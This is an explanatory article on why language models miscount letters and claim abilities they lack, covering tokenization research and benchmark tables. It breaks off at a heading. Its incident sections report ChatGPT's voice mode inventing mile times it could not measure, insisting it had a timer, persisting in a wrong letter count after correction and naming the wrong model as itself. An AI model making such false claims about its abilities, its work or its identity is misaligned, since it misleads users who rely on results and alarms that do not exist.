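# False claims of ability and unreliable counting in large language models, and what they mean for professional work

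## How language models read text and answer questions about themselves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how the text it has received is likely to continue. Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models, and people who work mainly with documents use them to draft, search, count and tidy. Two kinds of error matter in that work. A model may get a seemingly trivial operation wrong, such as counting the letters in a word or the entries in a list. It may also claim an ability it lacks, or report a job as finished when the job hasn't been done. Both errors seem odd in a system that writes fluently about almost anything, but less so to someone who knows roughly how the model gets from a question to a reply.

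### Tokens and next-token prediction

Developers train language models on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. As *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes, the model predicts what comes next at each point in a text. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation, then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives the real continuation a slightly higher probability.

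In use, the model repeats the same prediction in a loop. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model outputs an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The pick usually involves chance, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers.

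Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer one, or sometimes a single character. Before text reaches the model, a fixed program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number from its vocabulary, which typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. An algorithm builds this vocabulary from a large sample of text by merging sequences that often occur together until the vocabulary is full.

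A typical tokenizer splits "strawberry", the standard example, into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers instead of ten letters. A person can count the r's by looking at the letters. The model, as *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out, needs information about what is inside each token, in this case that "st" has no r, "raw" has one and "berry" has two. Training can supply this information, since the web contains many words that people have spelled out. It takes experiments to find out whether the splitting is what makes models miscount.

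The split also varies more than the example suggests. "Strawberry" with a space in front of it is a single token for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared tokenizers across developers and found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in Google's Gemini, six in GPT-5 and nine in Meta's early Llama models. They also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models all share one tokenizer, so if GPT-5 counts letters better than GPT-4o, a change of tokenizer cannot be the reason.

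A model's context window, measured in tokens, is the most text the model can process at once, including both input and output. Its size can depend on the subscription as well as the model, so a long contract could fit in the window on one plan but not on another. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the fast version of GPT-5.5 had a window of 16,000 tokens for free users and 128,000 for Pro and Enterprise users.

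### What a transformer layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token's number into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes how well that token matches each earlier one and adds in a weighted sum of information from those earlier tokens. The layer's MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a simple neural network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

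A language model has a fixed number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, puts every token through all 126 of its layers, whether the question is about the capital of France or the number of commas in a paragraph. To do more work on a harder question, the model has to produce more tokens or hand part of the work to another program.

### Three ways to answer "how many?"

A model asked how many r's are in "strawberry" can give a direct answer, meaning one given without writing out steps or running code. It then has to produce the "3" or "2" in a single pass through its layers. Barolo traces the early models' failures on multi-step mathematics to this tendency to answer in one or two tokens.

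A model can also write out steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If it writes a word with the letters separated, each letter becomes a separate token, and it can keep a running tally in the text for attention to use in later predictions. At first, users had to prompt models to work this way by including worked examples. Developers have since trained models to do it unprompted by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The tokens such a model writes while working towards its final answer are called reasoning tokens, and products often hide them.

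Working step by step helps models count, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) includes a reply from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which was asked to count the a's in a string of thirty to forty letters without using a tool. The model went through the string letter by letter, numbering each "a", and counted 27 when there were 26.

The remaining way is tool use, in which the model calls an outside program, such as a code interpreter, and reads the result. The model writes a request in a set format, naming a function and its inputs. The application around the model, not the model itself, carries out the request and pastes the output into the context window, and the model continues from there. For example, one line of code in the programming language Python always counts the r's in a word exactly.

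Even when code does the counting, the model may count the wrong column or make a mistake when copying the text into the code. In its help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. It also warns that a file may upload successfully but still be too large or too poorly structured for complete analysis. A count from such a file may be wrong because it leaves out part of the data.

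### Why the user may not know which way the answer came

The same product can use any of these methods, and the reply may not show which one it used. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* (a developer's published report on the tests it ran on a model) described a "router" that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on how complex the request looked, whether it needed tools and whether the user had typed something like "think hard about this". In 2026, users who selected the fast "Instant" option with GPT-5.5 could still get the reasoning version, and ChatGPT did not always display a trace of the reasoning when it was brief.

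By December 2026, paying users had more control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists thinking levels they can choose, from Instant to Pro. Some switching remains automatic. ChatGPT may continue with another model when a user reaches a usage limit, and customers on the Business plan have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking while Instant is selected. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has also been able to use a separate model for harder questions, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026).

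According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude chooses whether to write reasoning tokens on each request. An "effort" setting makes reasoning more or less likely, but no level guarantees it. At medium effort, the default for Claude Opus 5.5, the model may skip reasoning on simple queries, and it tends to reason less as a conversation grows longer. A request to count the r's in a word is short and looks simple, so it is plausibly the sort of request that gets a direct answer, though Anthropic does not use it as an example.

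Developers can also have the reasoning text omitted from responses. Anthropic still bills for those tokens, and the usage record shows how many there were, so a developer can check afterwards whether the model did any reasoning. Someone who receives the finished reply in an email has no such record. It is similarly unclear when ChatGPT uses code, since OpenAI states that it writes and runs Python for "some" data-analysis tasks without specifying which.

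For these reasons, a claim about whether "ChatGPT" can count means almost nothing unless it comes with the model's name, the date, and the test conditions, including whether the model could write out steps or run code. Two people using the same website on the same afternoon may get different counts, one wrong and one right, because different models answered or because the model ran code for only one of them.

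### Where a model's account of itself comes from

No part of the system described above contains a list of the model's own abilities. The model processes "Can you count the words in this file?" through the same loop as any other question and produces a likely continuation.

A model's training text partly determines which continuations are more likely. That text describes people, who can open files and count things, and older chatbots. It contains little about the product being used because it is always out of date. GPT-5's training text stopped at September 30, 2024, when articles about what GPT-5 could do did not yet exist. OpenAI released the model more than ten months later, on August 7, 2025.

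A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, and may treat a question as the opening of a longer document. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on judgments about which of several replies people prefer. Barolo notes that this training also encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user and to appear helpful at the expense of accuracy. Barolo gives the example of a model with no web access that is asked about today's weather in Vienna. It may make up a forecast or, with suitable training, reply that it cannot look the weather up. In both cases, the model gives a reply that training made likely, without checking what tools it has.

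A model's most specific information about itself comes from the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the one in force for that model from November 9. It gives the model its name, lists Anthropic's other products, mentions settings such as code execution, and marks the end of this information with the words "Claude's product knowledge ends here". The prompt also supplies facts that the model could not have produced otherwise. For example, it includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models for under three weeks in June 2026, and adds that Claude knows this only from the notice because the events came after its training text ended. Another passage warns that the user may have selected a different model, Claude Fable 5, and that a safety mechanism may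 have redirected the query to Opus 5. Without that passage, a user who asked "which model am I talking to, and why?" could easily get a confident wrong answer.

Models also receive descriptions of their tools as text. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, a model receives a list of the available tools when a developer connects it to a server. The published prompts are incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt did not mention. The reply gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra instructions that vary with the features switched on for the session. This explanation is probably right, though the evidence is a model's statement about itself.

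How far to trust a model's statements about itself depends on what the question asks for. When Willison had Claude list its tools with their exact descriptions in April 2026, the model could copy the answer from its context window. But if a user asks "How accurately do you count?", the context window usually holds no figure to copy. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that identical prompts can produce different answers about a model's own capabilities, and that other layers of the application may be completely opaque to the model. A confident tone is weak evidence of accuracy, since Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that chatbots can misjudge their own performance. Finding out how often models misdescribe themselves, and why, requires measurement.

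### Wrong results and false claims

A wrong result is an output that differs from the correct answer to a well-defined operation. Anyone can identify a wrong result by repeating the operation by hand or with a reliable program. For counting, this means comparing two numbers.

Text cleaning means removing or correcting specified defects in a text or table while leaving everything else unchanged. It can fail by leaving some duplicates in place or by changing a figure that was right. OpenAI presents cleaning data and merging columns as jobs for "a single prompt". The result depends heavily on whether the model runs code. A program changes only the parts of the file it is instructed to change, whereas a model working without code rewrites the whole text token by token and has to predict even the words that should stay the same.

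A hallucinated capability is a model's false claim that it can do something or has done something. Examples are "I can monitor this folder overnight" when the product cannot do so, and "I ran a script to count the rows" when no script ran. Checking such a claim requires the record of what the system did, especially the tool calls and reasoning tokens, because rereading the text will not expose the error. The user may not have access to that record.

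Either failure can occur without the other. A model may give the right count but falsely say it used Python. In the o1 reply with 27 a's, the model did write out the tally it promised, but the tally was wrong.

False claims of ability and unreliable counting combine when a model gives a wrong count and says it has checked. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a paper on a modified transformer, prints an example from the unmodified model for comparison. The prompt asked how many r's are in "strawberry" and invited the model to use any counting method. The model spelled the word out correctly, letter by letter, with all three r's. Under a heading about looking for the letter, it wrote that it saw one, and then it gave the total as two. The reply is laid out like a careful check, but the one r it reports seeing matches neither its spelling nor its total. This is one reply from one model,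 so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

When a model miscounts the letters in a short word and shows its working, the reader can catch the error. Without the working, it is hard to tell whether the claim "I have double-checked this" is true. If the hidden reasoning tokens contain a second count, the claim is true even though the count is still wrong. If they contain no second count and no code ran, the claim is a hallucinated capability. A user who receives a forty-page document with the message "I removed all the duplicates and changed nothing else" has the same problem, with far more text to compare.

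## Public incidents: wrong counts and abilities that were not there

Many people who believe that chatbots can't count got the idea from a screenshot or short video. These are poor evidence of how often models fail. But a few are worth examining in detail because someone at the company that built the product publicly explained how the reply came about, which ordinary users almost never learn.

### The "strawberry" question

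In 2024, asking a chatbot how many r's are in "strawberry" became the internet's standard example of an odd AI failure. Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time. The question was easy to share because any reader could check the answer without knowing anything about AI.

The question has become a less useful test since it became famous, because the web is now full of pages that give the answer and a newer model can produce "three" without counting anything. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* raises this doubt about the models that now pass. A less familiar test word avoids the problem, and text products still got such words wrong in June 2026. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, kept suggesting that "Google" contains p's. ChatGPT had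 trouble when Yank-Jacobs asked it for the n's in the days of the week.

### The mile run

A video maker known as Husk posts clips in which ChatGPT's voice mode fails at small requests. In one that spread widely in spring 2026, Husk told ChatGPT he was going to run a mile and asked it to time him. About five seconds later, he said he was back. *ChatGPT's hilarious timer fiasco* (Sherman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave him a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds.

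According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, Husk then objected that the run had lasted only seconds, and ChatGPT replied, "I promise I'm giving you the real time." Husk said it could admit it if it wasn't able to do this. ChatGPT answered that he was welcome to double-check and that it was doing its best. When he asked once more whether the time was ten minutes, it said "Yup!"

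ChatGPT hallucinated a capability when it accepted the job, which implied that it had a timer, and again when it reported a time, which implied that the timer had run.

In April 2026, Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called it "a known issue". He said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and guessed that it might take another year before something like that worked well. He promised that OpenAI would "add the intelligence into the voice models".

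The invented time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds in some accounts comes from a second clip, which Husk made after the interview and which Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* describes. Husk first got ChatGPT to confirm that it could keep time, an ability it called "just a basic part of what I can do". He then played it Altman's remarks. ChatGPT replied that Altman was talking about "some voice models" and that it did have the ability. When Husk asked it to time another mile and announced almost at once that he had finished, it gave his time as 7:42. The Mary Sue's *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature* also gives 10:12 for the first clip, so the outlets don't contradict one another but report times that ChatGPT made up in two different clips.

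Both times are believable for an amateur running a mile, as one would expect from a model that had no clock reading to copy and generated a likely answer instead. Sherman writes that the clip showed ChatGPT to be "programmed to lie" about the timer, but Altman's explanation doesn't depend on such programming. The model had no timer, and nothing in the system reliably caused it to disclose this.

His explanation also makes the case unusually good evidence, because as head of the company he ruled out that the tool existed somewhere in the product. An outsider who suspects a model of claiming a tool it lacks can rarely do that.

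Other users have run into the same false "yes". In *Timer Simulation and Expectation alignment*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, van de Walle describes asking ChatGPT whether it could set a timer and being told that it could. ChatGPT could not alert him when the time came, because nothing was running between his messages. It could only note a future time and compare it with the current one if he asked again later. Van de Walle argues that the misleading answer does more harm than the missing feature, since people may depend on an alarm that will never go off. He observed the "yes" directly, but he wrote the post with ChatGPT, so the technical explanation is partly the model's account of itself and deserves some caution.

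### The gap between voice mode and the stronger models

The voice in these clips was far from OpenAI's best model, though listeners could easily have thought otherwise. On April 10, 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people assumed. When asked when its training text ended, it gave April 2024, from which Willison concluded that it belonged to the generation of GPT-4o. Two news reports provide firmer evidence than the model's own answer. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* had already reported that voice used a different model from text chat at a time when text users could have GPT-5.1. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives acknowledged in July that voice's lack of access to the best models had been a limitation for users.

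A comment from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy prompted Willison. Karpathy had contrasted the free voice mode's blunders with the work of Codex, OpenAI's paid coding agent, which could spend an hour coherently restructuring a whole code base. He gave two reasons for the gap. Software can be tested automatically, which provides a clear reward signal for training. It is also worth more to business customers, so AI developers put more effort into it.

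On July 8, 2026, OpenAI replaced the old voice model with GPT-Live, a system that divides the work between two models. One handles the conversation. It listens and speaks at the same time, and many times a second it determines whether to talk, wait or call a tool. For web search or deeper reasoning, it can pass the question to a stronger text model and speak the result when it arrives. At launch the stronger model was GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

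In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe a system that sends sound on its own fast path, where any delay can become an audible pause. The stronger model stays in a separate session with the start of the conversation already loaded, so it can respond quickly when called. The voice model can cover a short wait by talking, but not a long one.

This design can fail at counting because the weaker voice model first classifies a question as easy or hard. "How many e's are in this word?" sounds easy, and if the voice model treats it that way, the user gets the voice model's own answer, however good the background model is. The published test results don't show this weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 did far better than the old voice mode on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, but the system it tested had GPT-5.5 in the background.

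Within a day of the launch, Husk asked GPT-Live-1 how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". The model's answer was two. Another user tried "strawberry", and GPT-Live-1 got that wrong as well. An OpenAI engineer reposted Husk's video with a single expletive. Gizmodo noted that neither question tested the features OpenAI was advertising, and that the model seemed better at tasks such as live translation. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing GPT‑Live* having used the model for some weeks before release, including one hour-long conversation, and finding it very impressive.

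### "Seventeen"

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip dated September 13, 2026, in which Husk went back to the same word. This time ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's. It also told him that its underlying model was GPT-6, "pretty much" the smartest model there was. It then spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, and concluded, "Those are three e's."

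Husk kept pointing out the fourth e. After about the fifth attempt, ChatGPT said "Alright" and went quiet. When he asked whether that meant it agreed, it said, "No, it's still three."

An OpenAI employee replied to Husk online that the model in the video was GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6, and that it could have delegated the question to a stronger model but had not. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections wouldn't cause it to delegate, and the employee called that a "good point".

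The claim about GPT-6 was false of the model that was speaking, but Voice could use GPT-6 for some questions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Voice had been able to pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra since September 9, four days before the clip, and users were to choose the model with the same controls as in text chat. Someone whose plan allowed it could therefore select GPT-6 Astra, start talking, and hear an answer produced without it. The voice model may have received text naming GPT-6 as part of the product, but the employee's reply doesn't establish where the claim came from.

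GPT-Live-1 answered the same question with "two" in July and "three" in September, and both answers were wrong. Each clip records only one attempt, so the difference may be due to chance, or OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The release notes from mid-August to October 30 list neither a timer for Voice nor any change in how it counts. At launch, OpenAI credited GPT-Live with "a better sense of time", meaning the timing of a conversation. On August 21 it gave ChatGPT a better idea of the user's local time, but this would help a model work out how long a run took only if it had also recorded the start. OpenAI doesn't say that Voice does this.

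Since late August, even free ChatGPT users have been able to create up to three scheduled tasks, which run once or at most daily, within flexible time windows. These tasks can't time a mile, but they do mean that whether ChatGPT can remind someone later depends on which part of the product they are using.

GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI released on October 15, has more natural accents and more varied phrases to signal that it is searching. The announcement does not mention counting or any new rule for when to delegate. In November, OpenAI's help page for the feature, *ChatGPT Voice*, listed web search, memory, plugins and images among the things Live can use, but it did not list a timer. According to the page, the two older voice modes will retire on December 11, 2026. Altman's year runs until about April 2027.

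### Persistence, and not knowing which model answered

In both cases ChatGPT kept to its answer despite evidence that would have convinced a person: its own spelling of the word, and a recording of its maker's chief executive. This is a little surprising, because chatbots are prone to sycophancy. One possible explanation is that when a conversation already contains "three" several times, another "three" is the likely continuation. But the clips can't show that this behavior is typical, because a video of ChatGPT correcting itself would have been less funny and Husk would have had less reason to post it.

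In each case the product also gave wrong information about itself, which matters more for work than the first similarity. When Husk asked which model was answering him, the product gave a wrong name. He has probably tested this voice mode in public more than anyone outside OpenAI, yet he learned which model it was only because an employee told him.

On September 10, three days before the "seventeen" clip, OpenAI began selling the same model, GPT-Live-1, to developers, who choose which text model supports it. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a cheaper text model for scheduling and order updates and GPT-6 Astra for complex customer issues. Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in a service that answers calls to restaurants about reservations and food orders. A caller who asks how many items are on an order cannot tell whether the voice model answered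 without the text model.

### How much a clip can prove

A genuine recording proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often, because no one knows how many attempts went unrecorded or unposted. Husk's videos are heavily selected, and the platforms reward him for making people laugh. *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content* (Sandlin, 2026) recommends them to anyone who needs a laugh over lunch. *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (Axios, 2026) reports that his posts consistently draw reactions equal to more than 10% of his follower count, while Instagram accounts of that size average under 1%.

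A steady supply of clips is weak evidence of how often the model fails. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through Voice, Dictation and similar features. If each of them made one request a week and one request in a million went badly wrong, there would still be 150 failures a week, far more than someone would need to post a video every day. The same supply would also be possible if the model miscounted "seventeen" every time.

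The clips are also a poor guide to other products. Axios quotes a typical comment from a viewer who says that Husk's videos bring them back to reality whenever they start to believe AI will replace humans. The newsletter, which is written for executives and worries that such clips slow adoption, objects that this draws a very broad conclusion from a very narrow failure. That objection is right, because a voice model's failure to time a run gives a law firm almost no information about a text model that can write and run code. But it doesn't follow that the problem is confined to voice, given the June 2026 letter counts in text and the claim by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to have run code on a laptop.

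Because of what Altman said, the timer case supports a wider conclusion than the counting cases do. If the voice model had no timer, no user, filmed or not, ever got a real measurement from it. The clips can't show how many users got an invented time and how many were told that the model couldn't time them.

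## Experiments on letters inside words, and how far tokenization explains the errors

Measuring how often a model fails requires many questions with known answers. Questions about the letters in words are easy to generate because a short program can pick a word and a letter, put both into a fixed sentence and compute the right answer. Several groups have used such questions to measure error rates and to test the popular explanation that tokenization causes the errors.

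### CharBench

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, built a test roughly a hundred times larger than earlier ones. They drew 175,000 strings from MiniPile, a public text collection, and balanced the lengths from four to ten characters so that no length would dominate. They then asked four kinds of question:

- Counting a letter: how many times "s" appears in "mississippi" (4).
- Counting distinct letters: how many different characters "balloon" contains (5).
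- Finding a first position: where "e" first appears in "cheese", counting from 0 (2).
- Finding a last position: where "n" last appears in "cinnamon", counting from 0 (7).

The prompt demanded a number and nothing else, so every model had to give a direct answer. These are the percentages the seven models got right:

| Model | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | First position | Last position | Overall |
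|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 | 34.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 50.3 |

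The "strawberry" type of question was the easiest of the four. Models did much worse when they had to say where a letter was. Part of that gap may come from the numbering, which starts at 0. A model that starts at 1, as most people do, gets every position wrong by one even if it has located the letter.

All seven models are now old. Uzan and Pinter needed models with public tokenizers, which excluded several of the leading models at the time. The table shows how well these models answered without intermediate steps, and it is a poor guide to a 2026 model that can reason or run code.

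The letter-counting scores also need to be compared with guessing, because most letters appear only once in a word. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked models about 500 English words in which the chosen letter appeared 1.22 times on average, so the right answer must have been "1" for at least 77% of the words. A program that always replied "1" would therefore have beaten all eight small open models they tested, which scored between 27% and 61%. GPT-4o scored 82%, only a little above 77%. If letters repeat about as rarely in CharBench, a good part of the 77.3% average there could also come from guessing "1".

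Some models do guess this way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a test on which small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly. Percentages from different letter tests are hard to compare without knowing how often each answer was the correct one.

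When Xu and Ma rephrased the letter question in five ways, GPT-4o's score ranged from 82% to 93%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's ranged from 22% to 55%. They conclude that better prompts won't solve the problem, because no wording helped consistently across models and tasks. That seems right, but the results also mean that a model's score depends partly on how the researchers worded the question.

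### Separating the letters

The most direct way to test the tokenization explanation is to change how the text splits and see whether accuracy changes. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) did this in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* without changing the tokenizer. They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and wrote each string in four ways that have the same correct count: as a solid block, with spaces between the letters, with commas and spaces, and with each letter in its own quotation marks, separated by commas. A tokenizer usually merges the letters of a solid block into groups of two to four. Spaces and commas keep the letters apart, though a letter can still merge with the separator next to it. Quotation marks prevent this too, so each letter becomes its own token.

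They gave the strings to GPT-4o mini with tools switched off, and asked either for a direct answer or for a running count written out step by step. For strings of 10 to 20 letters, it counted the a's correctly this often:

| | Direct answer | Written-out steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solid block | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Each letter its own token | 50.7% | 96.8% |

Separating the letters and writing out steps each helped somewhat, but only the combination came close to removing the errors. The pattern was starker for strings of 30 to 40 letters, where direct answers were right less than 11% of the time in every format. With written steps, accuracy rose from 2.0% for solid blocks to 56.1% for fully separated letters. The largest change, about 80 percentage points, was in counting b's in strings of 20 to 30 letters with written steps. When the model counted a's, b's and e's in solid blocks of more than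 20 letters, it was less accurate with written steps than when it answered directly.

In the longest solid blocks, every wrong count of a's was too low, as one would expect if the model overlooked letters inside merged tokens. When each letter had its own token, most errors were small, typically undercounts of one to three.

Tokenization alone doesn't explain two of Zhang and colleagues' results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested only with written steps, did best with plain commas (91.4% for a's in the longest strings) and slightly worse with quotation marks (87.3%), even though quotation marks separate the letters more cleanly. The researchers suspect that the extra marks made the written steps too long. Rare letters were also easier to count than common ones. In strings of 80 to 100 fully separated letters, GPT-4o mini was right 61.6% of the time for z and 51.9% for e. Each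 letter was already its own token, so tokenization cannot account for the difference.

Xu and Ma tested real words and reached nearly the opposite view of tokenization. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in a separate test they fed the queried word to the models as single-character tokens without changing the rest of the question. Neither change noticeably improved results, and some models got worse. Reasoning helped on all four of their tasks, which were counting a letter, finding a word's length, counting its distinct letters and checking whether it contained a given sequence. With reasoning, GPT-4o came close to 100%. In one example, Llama 3 said that "confusable" has two a's when it answered directly, but correctly found one when it spelled the word out first.

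Xu and Ma say they have refuted the tokenization explanation. No single test of this kind can do that much.

The step-by-step reasoning that worked so well for GPT-4o also separates the letters, because spelling a word out gives each letter its own token. Spelling out is easy for a familiar word and harder for a random block such as "abaa", which may be why written steps fixed the errors on Xu and Ma's words but not on Zhang and colleagues' solid blocks. Xu and Ma did not ask for steps when they separated the letters, and in that condition GPT-4o mini still got half of the short strings wrong.

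Some disagreement remains, because GPT-4o mini did gain about 20 points from separated letters alone. Differences between the tests could explain this. A random string may contain ten a's, whereas the answer for a real word is usually one, and most of Xu and Ma's models were small and counted badly in any format.

### Why correlation and intervention can give different answers

Uzan and Pinter left the words as they were and looked for properties that were associated with wrong answers. They used Pearson's correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. A negative value here means the model was right less often as the property increased.

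When models counted a letter in a word, the number of tokens in the word had almost no relation to accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.05. The correlation was stronger for word length (−0.21) and for the number of times the letter actually appeared (−0.31). For GPT-4o the three figures were 0.01, −0.10 and −0.34. All of these correlations are modest, and even the strongest, −0.34, accounts for only about 12% of the variation in whether the answer was right.

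The link with the true count may partly reflect guessing. Models tended to undercount, and a model that tends to answer "1" will be right when a letter appears once and wrong when it appears three times, however the word is split into tokens. Mistral 7B, the weakest model overall, had the strongest such correlation, −0.53. Guessing may also have affected the results for distinct letters. Several models did far better on words with few repeated letters, where the word's length is nearly or exactly the right answer.

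Tokens mattered more when the task was to give a letter's position. Finding the position of the b in "strawberry" requires the information that "st" and "raw" have five letters in total and that "berry" begins with b. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with correlations of −0.25 for the letter's first position and −0.26 for its last. No other property predicted its errors on these tasks better. For DeepSeek-V3, however, how far into the word the letter first appeared was a much stronger predictor than token length.

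The −0.05 doesn't prove that tokenization is harmless for counting. CharBench compares words with one another, and all of them have passed through a tokenizer, so tokenization could reduce accuracy by a similar amount on every word without affecting the comparison. The number of tokens also can't vary much in strings of four to ten characters. Opposite effects could cancel out too, since a word in more pieces gives the model more to add up, but each piece is shorter and its letters may be easier for it to identify.

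Interventions avoid these problems but introduce others. Typing commas and quotation marks between letters changes the tokens, but it also lengthens the input and lays it out as a list. Uzan and Pinter object that such text differs from the model's training data. The separator can matter a great deal, even among current models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model counted a's reliably up to 89 with commas between them but only up to 19 with section signs. Xu and Ma force single-character tokens without adding punctuation, but a model that learned "berry" as one token has had little training on it as five.

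The correlations show which words are hard for a model that already uses tokens, and the interventions show what happens when such a model gets unusual input. Neither shows whether tokenization made the model bad at letters in the first place, which is a question about training.

### How models learn which letters a token contains

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained about 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language. Its vocabulary consisted of single characters and random "words" of four, six or eight characters, and each word was one token. They varied the number of words from 256 to about 33,000 and kept the other settings fixed.

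The experiment trained the models on 19 tasks. Seven involved whole words, such as reversing their order. The other 12 required knowledge of letters, such as deleting every r, which turns "Strawberries are red and sweet" into "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet". None of the 19 tasks involved counting, so the experiment tests knowledge of the letters inside a token separately from the ability to count.

On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time during training and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. Vocabulary size made much less difference on the whole-word tasks. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, a model of 10 million parameters had not reached the rise after 750,000 training steps. A model of 45 million parameters reached it after 180,000 steps, and one of 150 million after 81,000.

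Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up into one connected network. The model learns individual links between tokens and letters, and these are of little use until enough of them connect. The theory predicts that the waiting time grows with the square root of the number of words multiplied by the letters per word:

waiting time ∝ √(vocabulary size × letters per word)

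Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the wait by about 1.41. When the researchers doubled it from 8,192 to 16,384 words, the wait grew from 180,000 to 260,000 steps for the 45-million-parameter model (1.44 times as long) and from 81,000 to 110,000 steps for the largest model (1.36 times). Both ratios are close to the prediction, though two ratios are a weak test.

They also suggest that models learn this so slowly from ordinary text because people rarely write down which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them. When the researchers switched to sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of two real models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, their small standard model never learned the letter tasks.

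This experiment is better evidence that tokenization causes trouble than either the correlations or the reformatted strings, because only the vocabulary changed between runs. It is less clear how much of the trouble remains in commercial models, which can be thousands of times larger, because larger models learned considerably sooner. Commercial models have evidently learned to spell many common words. The experiment makes it plausible that they know the spelling of rarer tokens less well, but it did not test this.

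Tokenization also gives a model a little information about letters. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, randomized the letters in a small model's training text so that spelling followed no pattern. They could still predict from the model's token vectors whether a token contained a given letter with 58% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The order in which the tokenizer merges letters affects which tokens tend to follow one another, and the model learns those patterns. When the model was trained on ordinary text, accuracy was 80% for tokens of up to three characters and 62% for those of seven or more, which is consistent with GPT-4o's trouble with positions inside long tokens.

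Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, call tokenization a key factor in these errors and vary how they split training text into tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models reconstruct much of their letter knowledge in their middle and later layers, so a token's letters may not be available at the start of the calculation.

### Maps, tables and private numbers

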